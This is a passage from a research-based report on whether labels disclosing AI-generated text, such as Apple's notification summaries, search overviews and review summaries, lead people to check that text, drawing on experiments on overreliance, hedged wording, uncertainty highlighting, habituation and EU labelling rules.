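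Labels could matter more on the example screen than in some experiments because the screen mixes AI and human text, with a machine's paragraph above customers' reviews. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes a study of Airbnb hosts' profiles in which the belief that AI had written a profile lowered trust only if people thought they were looking at a mixture of human and AI texts. In earlier research on headlines, Altay and Gilardi report a similar pattern. An AI label lowered perceived accuracy by 1.9 percentage points when people saw only one kind of label, and by 3.63 when they saw AI labels and human labels side by side.

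When labeled and unlabeled text appear together, the unlabeled text may also seem more reliable than it is. Warnings on disputed news stories have had this effect on stories without warnings. AI labels did not have it in either of the headline experiments, so a label on the review summary probably won't make shoppers more gullible about the reviews underneath.

However, survey participants are paid to read and know that questions will follow, and most of the German participants still overlooked a plain sentence directly below a short text. Someone glancing at a lock screen is likely to notice less, which would bring all these effects closer to zero.

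The kind of error matters most. In the headline experiments, the false headlines were false because the stories were, and an AI label doesn't indicate whether a story is true. When Apple's software garbled the BBC's headlines, the stories were true and the summarizer introduced the errors. A notice that software had condensed the alert would have pointed to the source of the error and given readers a specific reason to open the article. Labels on phone alerts might therefore help readers tell true from false more than labels did in the headline experiments. Researchers could test this by taking real alerts, some of which the software had summarized wrongly, and comparing belief in the right and wrong summaries with and without Apple's notice.

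| Element | Closest experiment | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Search-box completion | None | A suggested query makes no claim to believe |
| Suggested reply | Hohenstein and colleagues | Recipients saw no label |
| News notification summary | Altay and Gilardi | The stories were false, not the summaries |
| Generated answer above search results | König and colleagues | All the advice was accurate, and nobody had searched for it |
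| Product review summary | König and colleagues | The texts gave advice and did not report other people's opinions |
| Ranked list with a one-line reason | None | The reason may be true without explaining the order |

If a label on a news notification reduces trust, it is also unclear whether readers would trust Apple or the newsroom less, because the notification comes from both. In Altay and Gilardi's experiments, seeing AI labels did not change how far participants said they trusted the news and journalists. That should reassure newsrooms a little, but the headlines in those experiments didn't name an outlet, whereas a phone alert for a BBC story shows the BBC's name.

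## Whether labels make people check

A reader who trusts a summary less may still not open the article behind it. Researchers can measure checking by counting actions like this, whereas distrust is an opinion. People can know that a system makes mistakes and follow it anyway. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) asked students to classify pictures of tissue samples with help from a simulated AI system that was wrong about 17% of them. Students who had read nothing about its accuracy afterwards estimated that 22% of its advice had been wrong, which was close to the true rate. They had still given its wrong answer for 29% of the pictures it misjudged.

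Researchers therefore have to record what people do to find out whether labels make them check more. The small drops in belief and trust that labels cause don't show this.

### Suggestions that carry an opinion

Writing assistants are convenient for studying how closely people scrutinize suggestions, because the software can log each one a writer accepts or ignores. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others had an assistant based on the language model GPT-3, which offered to continue the text whenever they stopped typing for three-quarters of a second. The researchers had secretly instructed it to praise social media in one group and criticize it in the other.

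The writers wrote 63% of their sentences without the assistant and took only 11.5% from it whole. About a quarter accepted nothing. Yet those whose assistant praised social media were twice as likely as people who wrote alone to argue that it is good. In a survey afterwards, 45% of them thought social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. Few noticed the slant. Only 10% of writers who already agreed with the assistant and 30% of those who disagreed with it found its suggestions unbalanced.

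The assistant had more influence on people who wrote quickly. On a scale from −1 to 1, it moved the opinion expressed in the posts by 0.38 among people who finished in under 160 seconds and by 0.20 among those who took four to six minutes. Hurried writers probably examine suggestions less, although slower writers may also hold firmer opinions.

Jakesch and colleagues did not warn participants about the slant, but a later study by Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others tested warnings. Dolan (2026) describes it in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing in education. Suggestions favoring the tests moved writers' opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, more than reading the same arguments as a list did. In the second, 1,097 people wrote about one of four subjects, including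 the death penalty and fracking, weeks after stating their views. The researchers told some of them that the assistant was biased, either before they started writing or immediately after they finished, but neither message reduced the shift.

This result is discouraging for origin labels, because a warning of bias is more specific than "AI-generated", and someone who presses a key to accept a suggestion probably already knows that software wrote it. But the warned writers may have been more careful even though their opinions shifted just as much. In the first experiment, opinions moved even among the 30% or so who accepted no suggestions, so a warned writer could have rejected every suggestion and still absorbed the argument. Williams-Ceci wonders whether a warning would work if people saw it beside the biased suggestions as they wrote.

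Most suggested replies on a phone do not contain arguments. A more ordinary risk is that a suggested reply accepts an invitation for the wrong day and the user sends it without noticing. Neither study tested this kind of mistake.

### Editing and reading text labeled as AI

An origin label can make people check a text more closely when they are already working through it. Cao and Zhou (2026), in *Human or machine?*, gave 60 master's students of translation two Chinese versions of a 460-word English passage about festivals, one by a professional translator and one by GPT-4. Half of the students saw the true labels and half saw them swapped, which separated the effect of the label from that of the text. Students made an average of 7.48 changes to a version labeled as AI, 18% more than the 6.35 they made to one labeled as human. Under the AI label, 3.3% of students made three changes or fewer,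 compared with 11.7% under the human label.

Cao and Zhou counted the changes students made, and a higher count does not mean that the students found more mistakes. An independent translator had judged the two versions broadly comparable, but the students gave lower marks to whichever version carried the AI label, 12.35 out of 15 compared with 13.67. The extra editing seems to reflect general distrust, in which people do more work on everything labeled as AI, whether or not it needs it.

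The setting also made the label more likely to have an effect. Students were told to revise each text and had up to half an hour to do it, unlike someone tapping a suggested reply. Every version carried one of the two labels, so part of the difference may come from students checking less carefully when they saw "human translation", a label that does not appear on the example screen.

*Evaluating Human Sensitivity to Gender Biased AI-Generated Content* (Serrano, Pantelidou and colleagues, 2026) measured reading time instead of edits. The researchers mixed 20 stereotyped statements from Google's autocomplete in Spanish, such as "Men suppress their feelings", with 20 accurate statements about gender written by people. Participants rated how much they agreed with each statement. In one condition, the researchers told them that some statements came from AI, but not which ones.

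Among the 58 people who took part both with and without this information, it changed neither their agreement with the autocomplete statements nor the time they spent on them (a median of 2.93 seconds without it and 2.97 with it). The time they spent on the human-written statements rose by 0.31 seconds, so any extra care went to those rather than to the autocomplete statements. Even that effect is uncertain, because it was statistically significant only among people who received the information in their second session.

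A notice that AI wrote some unspecified part of the text gives readers a reason for caution, but they can't tell which passages to check. This kind of notice resembles the advance notice that South Korean businesses may put in their terms of use.

### Opening the sources of a search answer

The most obvious way to check a generated search answer is to open a page it cites. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025), which used recordings of Americans' browsing in March 2025, reports that people did this in about 1% of visits to pages with an AI overview, although 88% of the overviews cited at least three sources. The typical overview was 67 words long.

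The heading "AI Overview" does not make people check often. These data cannot show whether it has any effect, because every overview carried it. Without the heading, even fewer people might open a source, or the number might be the same.

Differences in why people were searching could explain part of the gap in clicks between pages with and without an overview. Only 8% of searches of one or two words produced an overview, compared with 53% of searches of ten words or more. Someone who types a long, precise question may be satisfied by one sentence, and so have less reason to click than someone who types "bbc" to get a link.

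Pew also had to reconstruct what people saw by using software to repeat their searches in April, so it may have counted some people as having seen an overview that did not exist when they searched. Clicks are an imperfect measure of checking because people may open a source to read more, or check an answer by searching again, which Pew recorded as staying on Google.

Even the randomized experiment in which overviews reduced clicks on unpaid results by 38% tested the effect of the answers, not their heading. To measure the heading's effect, Google would have to remove it for a random group of users. This would probably be unlawful in the EU, since Article 50(1) probably requires a notice, but Google could compare different notices there.

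### Telling people how often the AI is wrong

A company can also disclose that errors are likely, with or without saying that the output came from AI. Vicente and Matute tested several such disclosures in three experiments with 616 people. Participants had the easy task of deciding whether each tissue sample contained more dark or light cells. The simulated AI always gave the wrong advice on one type of sample.

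| Experiment | What participants read first | Wrong answers on the samples the AI misjudged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% of the AI's recommendations are wrong | 13% |
| 1 | 80% of the AI's recommendations are correct | 20% |
| 1 | Nothing about accuracy | 29% |
| 2 | AI systems can be biased and make mistakes | 17% |
| 2 | No warning | 30% |
| 3 | AI systems can be biased and make mistakes | 32% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% |
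| 3 | The same warning, but no AI advice | 4% |

The first two messages contain the same information, but only people who read that 20% of the advice was wrong did reliably better than the uninformed group, and only in the second half of the assisted task. Those who read this warning did not make more mistakes on samples where the AI was right, so they had not started rejecting its advice in general.

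The general warning is closer to what companies show, such as Google's "Generative AI is experimental". It nearly halved errors in the second experiment but made no detectable difference to AI-assisted answers in the third, which used the same wording and almost the same procedure. These inconsistent results make the warning hard to recommend. It did seem to have a delayed benefit in the third experiment. After the researchers switched the AI off, unwarned participants kept repeating its mistake, while warned participants did not differ reliably from people who had never received its advice.

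Checking was also unusually easy in these experiments, because the evidence was on the screen next to the advice and took a moment to examine. To check a notification summary, a phone user has to leave the lock screen and read an article. Since warnings often fail even when checking takes a glance, they will probably have less effect when it takes a minute.

### Doubt in the wording of an answer

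Some systems could express doubt within the answer. *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered experiment with 404 people. Beginning an answer with words such as "I'm not sure, but..." made them less likely to agree with it and more accurate overall. An exploratory analysis suggests that they accepted fewer wrong answers, though they still accepted some. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

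Microsoft recommends that designers use such first-person hedges, but cautions that measures against overreliance can backfire and need testing with a product's actual users.

Small changes in wording can greatly affect how often people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% when it began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% when it began "I am certain it's". The figure for the mild phrase "I would answer it's" was 68%. All the published percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgments per phrase, so small differences between phrases mean little, but the gap between 4% and 96% is too large to be chance.

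That sensitivity is useful only if the system hedges when it is likely to be wrong. If it opened every answer with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", people would ignore nearly all of its correct answers. Hedges also take up space, and "I'm not sure, but" would fill a third of a twelve-word notification. A news alert that began this way might also make readers think the newsroom doubted its story.

### Highlighting the doubtful figure

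A system can also mark the detail most likely to be wrong. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) measured how much people over-rely on an AI search tool, then tested this kind of marking. Participants imagined running a delivery service and had to choose the SUV with more cargo space for its length.

In the first experiment, 90 people used either an ordinary search engine or a tool that used the language model GPT-3.5 to answer in prose. The tool cut the average time per choice from 3.4 minutes to 1.6, and on four easy comparisons its users chose correctly about as often as people using ordinary search. The fifth comparison included a Toyota for which the model tended to give the wrong cargo space. On that comparison, 93% of people using ordinary search chose correctly, compared with 47% of those using the AI tool.

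Of the 51 people who had the AI tool, 30 asked it one question and accepted the answer. Nobody who received a wrong answer tried again. These participants rated the tool's results as just as reliable as the other group rated ordinary search results, so they apparently noticed nothing wrong.

In the second experiment, all 120 participants used an AI tool, but some saw colored highlights. A language model assigns a probability to each word or number it writes, and the software put a red background behind any measurement with a probability of 50% or less. On the difficult comparison, 26% of people without highlights chose correctly, compared with 53% of those who saw red highlights and 58% of those who also saw green highlights on the more probable figures.

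The improvement came from participants checking more often when the tool was wrong. Spatharioti and colleagues looked at participants who had asked the tool to compare the two cars directly. Without highlights, only 2 of 19 asked a useful follow-up question in either of the last two comparisons, one of which the tool got right and the other wrong. With highlights, 5 of 24 followed up when the answer was correct and 15 of 31 when it was wrong. The origin labels on headlines did not help people distinguish right from wrong in this way.

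The conditions were close to ideal, however. The researchers gave the tool the true measurements for every question except the first one in the last comparison, so low probabilities tended to coincide with errors, and asking again could produce the right figure. A real search engine can assign a high probability to a wrong answer and repeat the mistake when asked again. The researchers note that such probabilities are not necessarily a good guide to correctness. They also had to use an older model, GPT-3, because its successor did not provide the probabilities. They took the idea of highlighting from "Generation probabilities are not enough", a study of AI-written code by Vasconcelos and colleagues.

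More than four in ten people with highlights still chose the wrong car.

### Rejecting good advice along with the bad

Bo and colleagues got a less favorable result in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), using harder problems and 400 participants. Some problems were logic questions from the LSAT, an admission test for American law schools, and others involved estimating numbers from images. Participants answered alone, then saw a language model's advice and answered again. The advice came with a disclaimer, with uncertain parts highlighted, or with the answer left implicit.

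These measures reduced overreliance but generally did not improve appropriate reliance, which means accepting good advice as well as rejecting bad advice. This is most likely because people also rejected correct answers. In some contexts, participants became more confident after wrongly accepting or rejecting advice.

Highlighting may have done better in the car experiment because those participants could resolve their doubts by asking the tool again and comparing the figures. Someone who doubts the answer to a logic puzzle has nothing to look up and can only fall back on their own first answer, which may be worse than the model's. A label that raises doubt is most useful when better evidence is easy to get.

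### Deciding before seeing the answer

Designers can encourage people to think before accepting a recommendation without labelling it, for example by asking them to decide for themselves before the software shows the AI's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos studied such designs, which they call cognitive forcing functions, in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). The designs reduced overreliance significantly more than explaining the recommendation did.

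They had two drawbacks. People tended to trust and prefer the systems they performed worse with, so a company that judged designs by customer satisfaction would choose the wrong one. The benefit was also much greater for people with a high "need for cognition", meaning they enjoy effortful thinking, so the careless readers the measure is supposed to help may gain the least.

Bo and colleagues found that people who decide first can still misjudge which advice to take. Everyone in the study had to decide first, so the results do not show how much that step contributes.

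Only some parts of the example screen could work this way. Gmail could hold back its suggested reply until the user had typed a few words, and a shop could put its summary below the reviews instead of above them. A search engine could keep its answer collapsed until the user had looked at the results. This wouldn't make sense for a notification summary, because the user has no opinion on a news story they haven't heard about.

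### What an extra check finds

Checking takes time, so its value depends on how often it uncovers a mistake. How often it does depends on which answers people choose to check.

Suppose 11 of every 100 search answers are wrong, the same share as the AI Overview claims that Xu and colleagues found unsupported. If people behaved as they did in the car experiment, those without highlights would check about 10 of the 100 answers, including 1 wrong one. Those with highlights would check about 24, including 5 wrong ones. Highlights would therefore lead to about 13 more checks, 4 of them on wrong answers.

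Suppose an origin label led to the same 13 additional checks. Because the label is identical on right and wrong answers, people would probably spread those checks evenly, and only one or two would fall on a wrong answer. The calculation rests on a few dozen participants and an experiment that made highlighting easy, so the exact numbers don't matter much. But a good highlight still finds more errors per check than a label that increases all checking equally, which finds errors only at the rate at which they occur.

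In the first car experiment, people who used ordinary search avoided the AI tool's mistake but took more than twice as long per choice. If a label persuaded users to confirm every answer independently, they would recover the lost accuracy but give up most of the time they had saved. That could be worthwhile for a drug dose, but it is not for the boiling point of ethanol.

An origin label may still help people who know that AI makes mistakes and only need to learn that AI wrote the text. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), participants answered medical questions with an AI system and could check its answers through links or a search. Many checked often, even when the system gave no sign of uncertainty, because AI had given them wrong answers before. But participants knew they were using AI, the questions were serious, and the checking tools were prominent. Others checked nothing, including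 one who explained, "I trusted the AI".

Several participants in the same study found it hard to act on detailed warnings that gave certainty values, because they did not understand how the system had arrived at those values. A shopper knows roughly what "AI-generated" means, but may not know whether "72% certain" beside a sentence about a rucksack's straps refers to the straps, the reviews or the software.

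For most summaries, a company could offer something more precise than a probability. A shop's software could compare each sentence of its summary with the reviews and show "Based on 14 of 1,000 reviews" beside a claim that few customers made. A phone could withhold a news summary if a check found a name or number missing from the original alert. These measures would need testing too, especially the count, which might look authoritative enough to discourage people from reading the reviews.

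### Elements without a direct test

None of these experiments compared labeled and unlabeled versions of any element on the example screen while recording whether people checked them. The closest evidence is for the generated search answer. Spatharioti and colleagues tested a similar tool and counted follow-up questions, but they varied the highlighting rather than a notice about the answer's origin.

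The nearest evidence on suggested replies comes from studies of writing assistants whose suggestions favored one opinion and of translators who had half an hour to edit. The nearest evidence on search completions comes from a survey by Serrano and colleagues, in which people rated autocomplete statements. The participants were not searching for anything, so they couldn't reject a suggestion the way people normally would, by ignoring it and typing their own query.

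None of these studies includes a comparable test of summaries of notifications, emails or product reviews, or of the reasons shown under ranked items. Each would need its own measure of how closely people check it. For a review summary, researchers could record whether shoppers scroll down to the one-star reviews. For a reason such as "Because you bought hiking boots", they could record whether shoppers change the sorting or look further down the list, but neither action would show whether the reason was faithful to how the items were ranked. Shoppers have no source to open, so a label could make them doubt the reason without giving them a way to check it.

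For notification summaries, a useful measure of a label's effect is how much more often people open the article when the summary is wrong than when it is right. Total taps are a less careful measure because a good summary gives many readers all they want, and a label that doubled the number of taps might only waste their time. Readers usually can't tell from the summary alone whether it is wrong, so a fixed line such as "Summarized by Apple Intelligence" could increase the difference between the two rates only if some wrong summaries already look odd enough to raise suspicion.

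## How wording, placement and repetition change what a label does

A fixed label under a summary can get readers to check the summary only if they see the label, understand it and know which text it refers to. It also has to keep prompting them to check after they have seen it a hundred times. EU law sets minimum standards for some of these conditions, but most depend on the size, wording and position that companies choose for the label.

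### Seeing the notice

Article 50(5) of the AI Act requires disclosures to be clear and distinguishable. The European Commission considers a disclosure clear if people can notice, understand and access it, and distinguishable if they can easily tell it apart from other information and its surroundings. If Amazon printed "AI-generated from the text of customer reviews" as the last sentence of the review summary, in the same type, the words would be easy to understand but hard to tell apart from the summary. The Commission also rejects disclosures that people can easily miss in normal use, such as those in a manual or under several layers of menus.

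For interactive systems, the Commission lists notices that are insufficient when a company uses them alone. These include statements in terms and conditions (where South Korea allows businesses to give advance notice), ambiguous words such as "assistant", and technical descriptions such as "this system uses LLMs" that don't explain what this means for the user. A general statement such as "Services on this website use AI" fails because it doesn't identify the output it refers to. On a search page with a generated answer, two advertisements and ten links, a reader could apply that sentence to everything or to nothing. The heading "AI Overview" avoids this problem because it sits directly above the generated text.

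Each new person must be informed. If a family shares a tablet, a notice that appears only when the first person opens the app misses everyone else. The Commission is less clear about how often to repeat the notice. In paragraph 40 it says one prominent notice per person is likely to be enough in most cases, but in paragraph 143 it asks for one at the start of each session. Someone who searches every day for a year would see one notice under paragraph 40 and several hundred under paragraph 143.

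A notice can meet these standards and still go unread, as the note about ChatGPT did for most people in the German nutrition study. *Human or AI*, a report by the Canadian policy institute The Dais, found that small AI labels had no meaningful effect on trust or sharing. Only a full-screen label that covered the content until the user removed it significantly reduced exposure, and no social media platform uses one.

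A full-screen label would make little sense on a phone alert, because the user would have to dismiss it to read a twelve-word summary and could have opened the article with the same tap. Reduced exposure is also a questionable measure of success, since a full-screen label hides accurate summaries as well as wrong ones.

*That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) cites interviews in which visually impaired people struggled to use the visual cues that platforms put on AI content. A screen reader that ignores typefaces would not convey Apple's italics, but it can read out the words "Summarized by Apple Intelligence".

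### The EU's label and icon

The most detailed design rules are in the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission accepts as a way to show compliance. They cover deep fakes and AI-written text on matters of public interest, so they bind few companies for anything on the example screen. They are still useful for comparison.

Bontcheva and colleagues require the label's main visual element to be the capital letters "AI", both the same height. Signatories can choose the color, size and typeface as long as people can read and recognize the label. People must be able to recognize it at once, without tapping anything or paying sustained attention. On published text, the label can go at the top, near the headline or in a colophon (a short block of publication details) at the beginning, and it can cover only the part that AI wrote.

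Signatories can design their own label or use one of three free icons. One adds "generated" to the letters "AI", another adds "modified", and the third has only the letters, so that companies can add their own wording. In user tests in several member states, people noticed all the designs, but those with a word beside the letters did significantly better on noticeability and clarity. Bontcheva and colleagues report no sample size or scores, so readers can't tell how much the extra word helped.

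Smashing Magazine's *New EU Guidelines For AI Labelling* (2026), written for web designers, quotes the Commission's warning that using an icon "does not establish legal compliance by itself". The article recommends pairing any icon with plain text and making sure both stay with the content when people download or share it.

The EU's two terms, "AI-generated" and "modified", both suit a news summary poorly. The Commission would call the summary AI-generated, but Altay and Gilardi's headline experiments suggest that readers who see that term without an explanation assume no human was involved. "Modified" could suggest that the summary contains the journalist's own sentence in altered form. The Code encourages signatories to explain what the AI changed, perhaps in a second layer that opens when people tap the icon, but does not require it. "AI summary of our article" would be clearer than either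 icon, and readers would not have to tap anything to see it.

For single words and brief phrases, the Code lets a company put an indicator beside the phrase, or disclose the use of AI at the start of a session or when the person first uses the feature. The last two options are hard to reconcile with the Commission's guidelines, which apply the duty to each output and each person exposed to it. Someone who dismissed a notice in the morning may not remember it when an AI-generated headline such as "Council rejects stadium plan" appears at noon. An indicator beside the headline would comply with both the Code and the guidelines.

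### What people think the words mean

In an early study, Epstein and colleagues asked people in the United States, Mexico, Brazil, India and China which content various labels described. According to MIT Media Lab's *How should AI-generated content be labeled*, participants most closely associated "AI generated" and "AI manipulated" with content made using AI. They associated "deepfake" and "manipulated" with misleading content, whether or not AI had made it. A company that wants to disclose origin without accusing anyone of deception should therefore choose "AI generated".

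Translation can change a label's meaning. MIT Sloan reports that Chinese speakers in the study associated "artificial" with human involvement, while speakers of English, Spanish and Portuguese associated it with automation. The Code avoids part of this problem by using the letters "AI" in most countries, but the words beside them still need testing in each language.

Höltervennhoff and colleagues describe a later comparison by Gamage and others of ten label designs that differed in tone, color, position and detail. Every design led participants to believe that AI had generated or edited the content, but they trusted some designs more than others. None of the designs changed how much people engaged with the content.

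A label can disclose that AI was involved without showing how much it did. In April 2024, Meta announced a "Made with AI" label for pictures. Photographers who had used an AI tool for small changes, such as extending a background, found the label on their work and objected that it punished them for insignificant edits. The words were literally true of a photograph with an AI-extended background, but many people would take them to mean that AI had made the picture. Meta then revised the label, according to Tech Policy Press' *Lawmakers Push for AI Labels*.

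The reason a company gives for using AI can matter too. *Unspectacular Feed* describes a study by Li and Lu of AI-generated news images. People responded more favorably when the organization said it had used AI to protect someone's privacy than when it said it wanted to save money or gave no reason. They still trusted the organization less than if it had used a photograph. Giving a reason matters little for review summaries, whose purpose is obvious, but a clinic might lose less trust if it explained why it lets AI draft its messages.

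Emphasizing AI use more strongly can weaken a label's effect on perceived accuracy. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that labels lowered perceived accuracy, but by less when the researchers emphasized the use of generative AI more. The extra emphasis did not change the label's effect on the other outcomes, such as interest in the information and support for its argument.

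Bontcheva and colleagues state in the Code that disclosure is meant to tell people that content is artificial, not whether it is trustworthy. According to *Unspectacular Feed*, labels warning that a post could mislead, whether or not they mentioned AI, were better suited than origin labels to discouraging people from sharing misinformation. But someone has to decide which posts need such a warning, whereas software can attach "AI-generated" to everything it writes.

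### The sparkle icon

Many companies mark AI features with a sparkle, a small star or group of stars. *All That Sparkles Is AI*, by Pozos and Schmidt of Google, reports several Google studies with 2,000 participants in eight countries. Participants recognized that the sparkle meant AI in Google's products, and one star was enough. But they did not always know what the feature would do, such as whether it would write new text, analyze something or edit a picture.

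One of the studies tested the sparkle icon in Google Travel, where it labels search results as AI-generated. Participants understood that AI was involved but had no consistent idea of what that meant. They mostly wanted to know whether they could trust the information, and one said, "I only care if it's right."

Kate Kaplan of Nielsen Norman Group, a firm that studies how people use software, found that participants agreed the sparkle stood for something a little special, but their interpretations of it were "widely and wildly varied". The Digital Insider's *The Proliferation and Problem of the ✨ Sparkles ✨ Icon* quotes the passage. Companies also use sparkles for discounts, personalized advertisements and new content.

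These findings are compatible. Google tested its icon in its own products, where other AI features give people a clue to its meaning, and Kaplan expected the association with AI to get stronger over time. Pozos and Schmidt also found that surrounding text and the app's purpose help people understand an icon. They publish no recognition rates, so it is unclear how many people still misread it.

Even people who recognize the sparkle may not take it as a reason for caution. Pozos and Schmidt trace its use in branding to cleaning products, where it suggested something fresh and new. *Imposing AI* (2025), a critique of manipulative design, argues that presenting AI as magic creates vague expectations, which make poor results harder to criticize. This is an argument, not an experimental result, but it fits the sparkle's history. A shop that puts a sparkle on its review summary is partly advertising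 the summary. The icon would also fail the Code's design rules because it lacks the letters "AI".

### Whose words are these?

In December 2024, the week Apple Intelligence launched in the UK, iPhones showed an alert under the BBC's name that began "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione, accused of murdering the American insurance executive Brian Thompson, had not shot himself, and the BBC had not reported that he had.

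Apple's software places these summaries on top of a stack of notifications from the same app. This one put the Mangione story first, followed by stories about Syria and South Korea, all in a single line separated by semicolons, as 9to5Mac's *Apple Intelligence botched a notification summary about Luigi Mangione* shows. A reader therefore saw what looked like a list of BBC headlines, and nothing marked the first as less reliable than the others.

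The BBC reported that it had contacted Apple "to raise this concern and fix the problem", and that Apple declined to comment. According to TheWrap's *Apple AI-Generated News Alert Claims Luigi Mangione Shot Himself*, a BBC spokesperson defended the broadcaster's reputation as well as the facts of the story, calling BBC News "the most trusted news media in the world".

A later summary named Luke Littler as the winner of the world darts championship before he had played the final, and another falsely said that the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay. In January 2025 Apple made summaries for news and entertainment apps "temporarily unavailable", according to a statement quoted in Mediaite's *Apple Suspends AI News Alerts After False BBC Story*. The summaries returned in iOS 26 with the notice "Summarized by Apple Intelligence".

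The original design marked each summary with a small symbol, a limited form of disclosure that did not show readers whose words they were reading. The table compares four notices that could appear on an alert with the BBC's name.

| Notice | Does it disclose AI? | Whose software wrote the text? | What did the software do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small symbol | Only to people who know the symbol | Not stated | Not stated |
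| "AI-generated" | Yes | Not stated; readers may assume the BBC's | Not stated |
| "Summarized by Apple Intelligence" | Yes, to people who know the product | Apple's | Condensed something |
| "Apple's AI shortened this. The BBC has not checked it." | Yes | Apple's | Condensed the BBC's alerts, with no check by the BBC |

A plain "AI-generated" label might have made the BBC's problem worse, because many readers would probably have seen the BBC's logo beside it and concluded that the BBC was using AI to write its headlines. The EU's icon has the same weakness, because the Code does not require a label to name the company whose AI wrote the text. Apple's line would fail the Code's design rules because it lacks the letters "AI", but it gives the reader more useful information than the icon.

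Readers who know that Apple's software wrote the sentence can check it against the BBC's own alert and complain to Apple about any mistake.

The redesigned notice still depends on people reading a line of small print below a familiar name. A researcher could test it by showing people the alert for a few seconds and asking who wrote the sentence. If a large share answered "the BBC", the notice would have failed, even if everyone who read it understood it.

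The Commission wants AI agents to name the person they act for, but it asks for nothing similar when one company's software rewrites another company's text. If a newsroom labels its own AI-written alert and the phone's summarizer drops the label, the newsroom should, under the guidelines, take proportionate measures to keep the label visible, for example through its contracts with distributors, but it has little power to negotiate such a term with Apple.

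### The hundredth label

People respond less to a notice the more often they see it, an effect known as habituation. The Commission calls it "banner blindness" and wants companies to limit it by adapting their disclosures to the context. But it also wants periodic reminders in riskier situations, such as health, legal or financial advice. These reminders add to habituation, and the Commission doesn't suggest a maximum number.

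The best evidence on repetition comes from computer security. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) tracked people's brain activity and eye movements while they saw repeated warnings over five working days. Attention fell with repetition and recovered only partly between days. In a three-week field experiment, people also became less likely to heed permission warnings when they installed apps on their phones. They heeded the warnings longer if the warnings' appearance kept changing.

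Origin labels probably lose their effect faster than permission warnings, because a warning interrupts people and requires a decision, while a label such as "Summarized by Apple Intelligence" requires no action. In most experiments on AI labels, participants see a few texts in a single session, so the results reflect something close to a first encounter. The measured effects are small, and even these may overstate what a label does after a month.

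Varying a label's appearance would conflict with the EU's approach. The Commission recommends standardized symbols because people recognize them with less effort, and the Code's goal is a uniform design across companies. A label that looked different every week might attract more attention, but readers would have to work out each time that the notice was the same.

People also learn from experience to ignore a label, and new colors would not prevent that. Suppose a phone shows 30 labeled news summaries a day and one of them is wrong. An owner who opened the article behind each one would find nothing wrong 29 times out of 30. Most people would soon stop checking, which would be sensible given how little time they have. A notice that appeared only on doubtful summaries would be right more often and seen less often, so it should hold attention longer.

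Designers can at least avoid needless repetition. Cloudscape Design System, a set of guidelines for building software interfaces, recommends one label near the heading when AI produced every item in a list, so that users "are not overwhelmed". That would suit a ranked list in which a language model wrote all the reasons, but not a stack of notifications in which software had condensed only some alerts, because the reader needs to know which ones.

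A notice shown only once, such as the red warning Apple shows when someone turns on news summaries, avoids habituation, but people forget it. Repeating it occasionally might work better than showing it once or every time, though this would need testing over weeks rather than in one session.

### What readers infer from a missing label

Once people are used to labels on AI content, they may assume that anything without one is human-made, or even that somebody has verified it. Researchers who study fact-checking warnings call this the implied truth effect. According to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, the effect persists even when researchers explain the labeling policy to participants. A help page saying that unlabeled text may also come from AI would therefore probably not be enough to prevent it.

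Höltervennhoff and colleagues tested the risk directly with images. They asked 1,354 people in the United States and the EU to judge whether social media posts were true. The posts paired both true and false claims with AI-made and human-made images. One group saw no labels, a second saw "AI-Generated" on every AI-made image, and a third saw labels that were sometimes missing or on the wrong image.

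The labels helped participants reject false claims illustrated by AI-made images, with 84.9% of those posts correctly rejected when the image had a label and 82.1% when it did not. But people in the groups with labels were more likely to believe false claims beside human-made images, and more likely to doubt true claims beside AI-made ones. They seem to have used the label as a shortcut for judging the claim, although it described only the image.

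Overall, the groups with labels were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. On a scale where 0 means guessing, they scored 0.41, compared with 0.47 for the group without labels. For someone equally inclined to answer "true" or "false", that is roughly 58% correct compared with 59%. The effect is tiny and only just statistically significant, so it does not show that labels do serious harm, but it counts against the hope that they make people think harder about everything they see.

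Altay and Gilardi found no such effect on unlabeled headlines. The difference may arise because people treat a real photograph as evidence that something happened, so the absence of an AI label makes the claim beside it more convincing. People know that humans can write false headlines, so learning that a human wrote one gives them little reason to believe it.

The law makes a missing label especially hard to interpret. In the EU, an unlabeled article may be entirely human work, AI text that an editor reviewed, an AI translation, or AI text that a company failed to label as the rules require. Readers who expect a label on all AI text will mistake the last three for entirely human work.

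AlgoSoc, a research program that advised the Code's drafters, suggested a quality label that would also describe how a publisher had used AI and which safeguards it had applied. A careful newsroom could then show that it had checked an article, instead of leaving readers to draw conclusions from a missing notice. But careless publishers would have little reason to take part. *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products* (Pfeuffer, 2026) found that people judged unlabeled AI products much like products labeled as moderately trustworthy. A company that expected a low rating would therefore do better without a label, unless the law required a rating.

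## Arguments over which elements should be labeled

Readers can interpret a missing label only if they know which texts should have one, and people disagree about that. Much of the European argument appears in responses to two Commission consultations. The first ran from 4 September to 9 October 2025, before there were draft guidelines. Its questionnaire, reproduced in Homo Digitalis' *Stakeholder consultation on transparency requirements for certain AI systems* (2025), asked among other things when an interaction with AI is obvious. The second consultation, in May and June 2026, concerned the draft guidelines.

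Most positions resemble one of four rules. A company could label every AI-generated element, label only those with serious consequences or a vulnerable audience, disclose the use of AI only where users would otherwise be misled, or replace AI labels with information about sources, likely errors and commercial interests.

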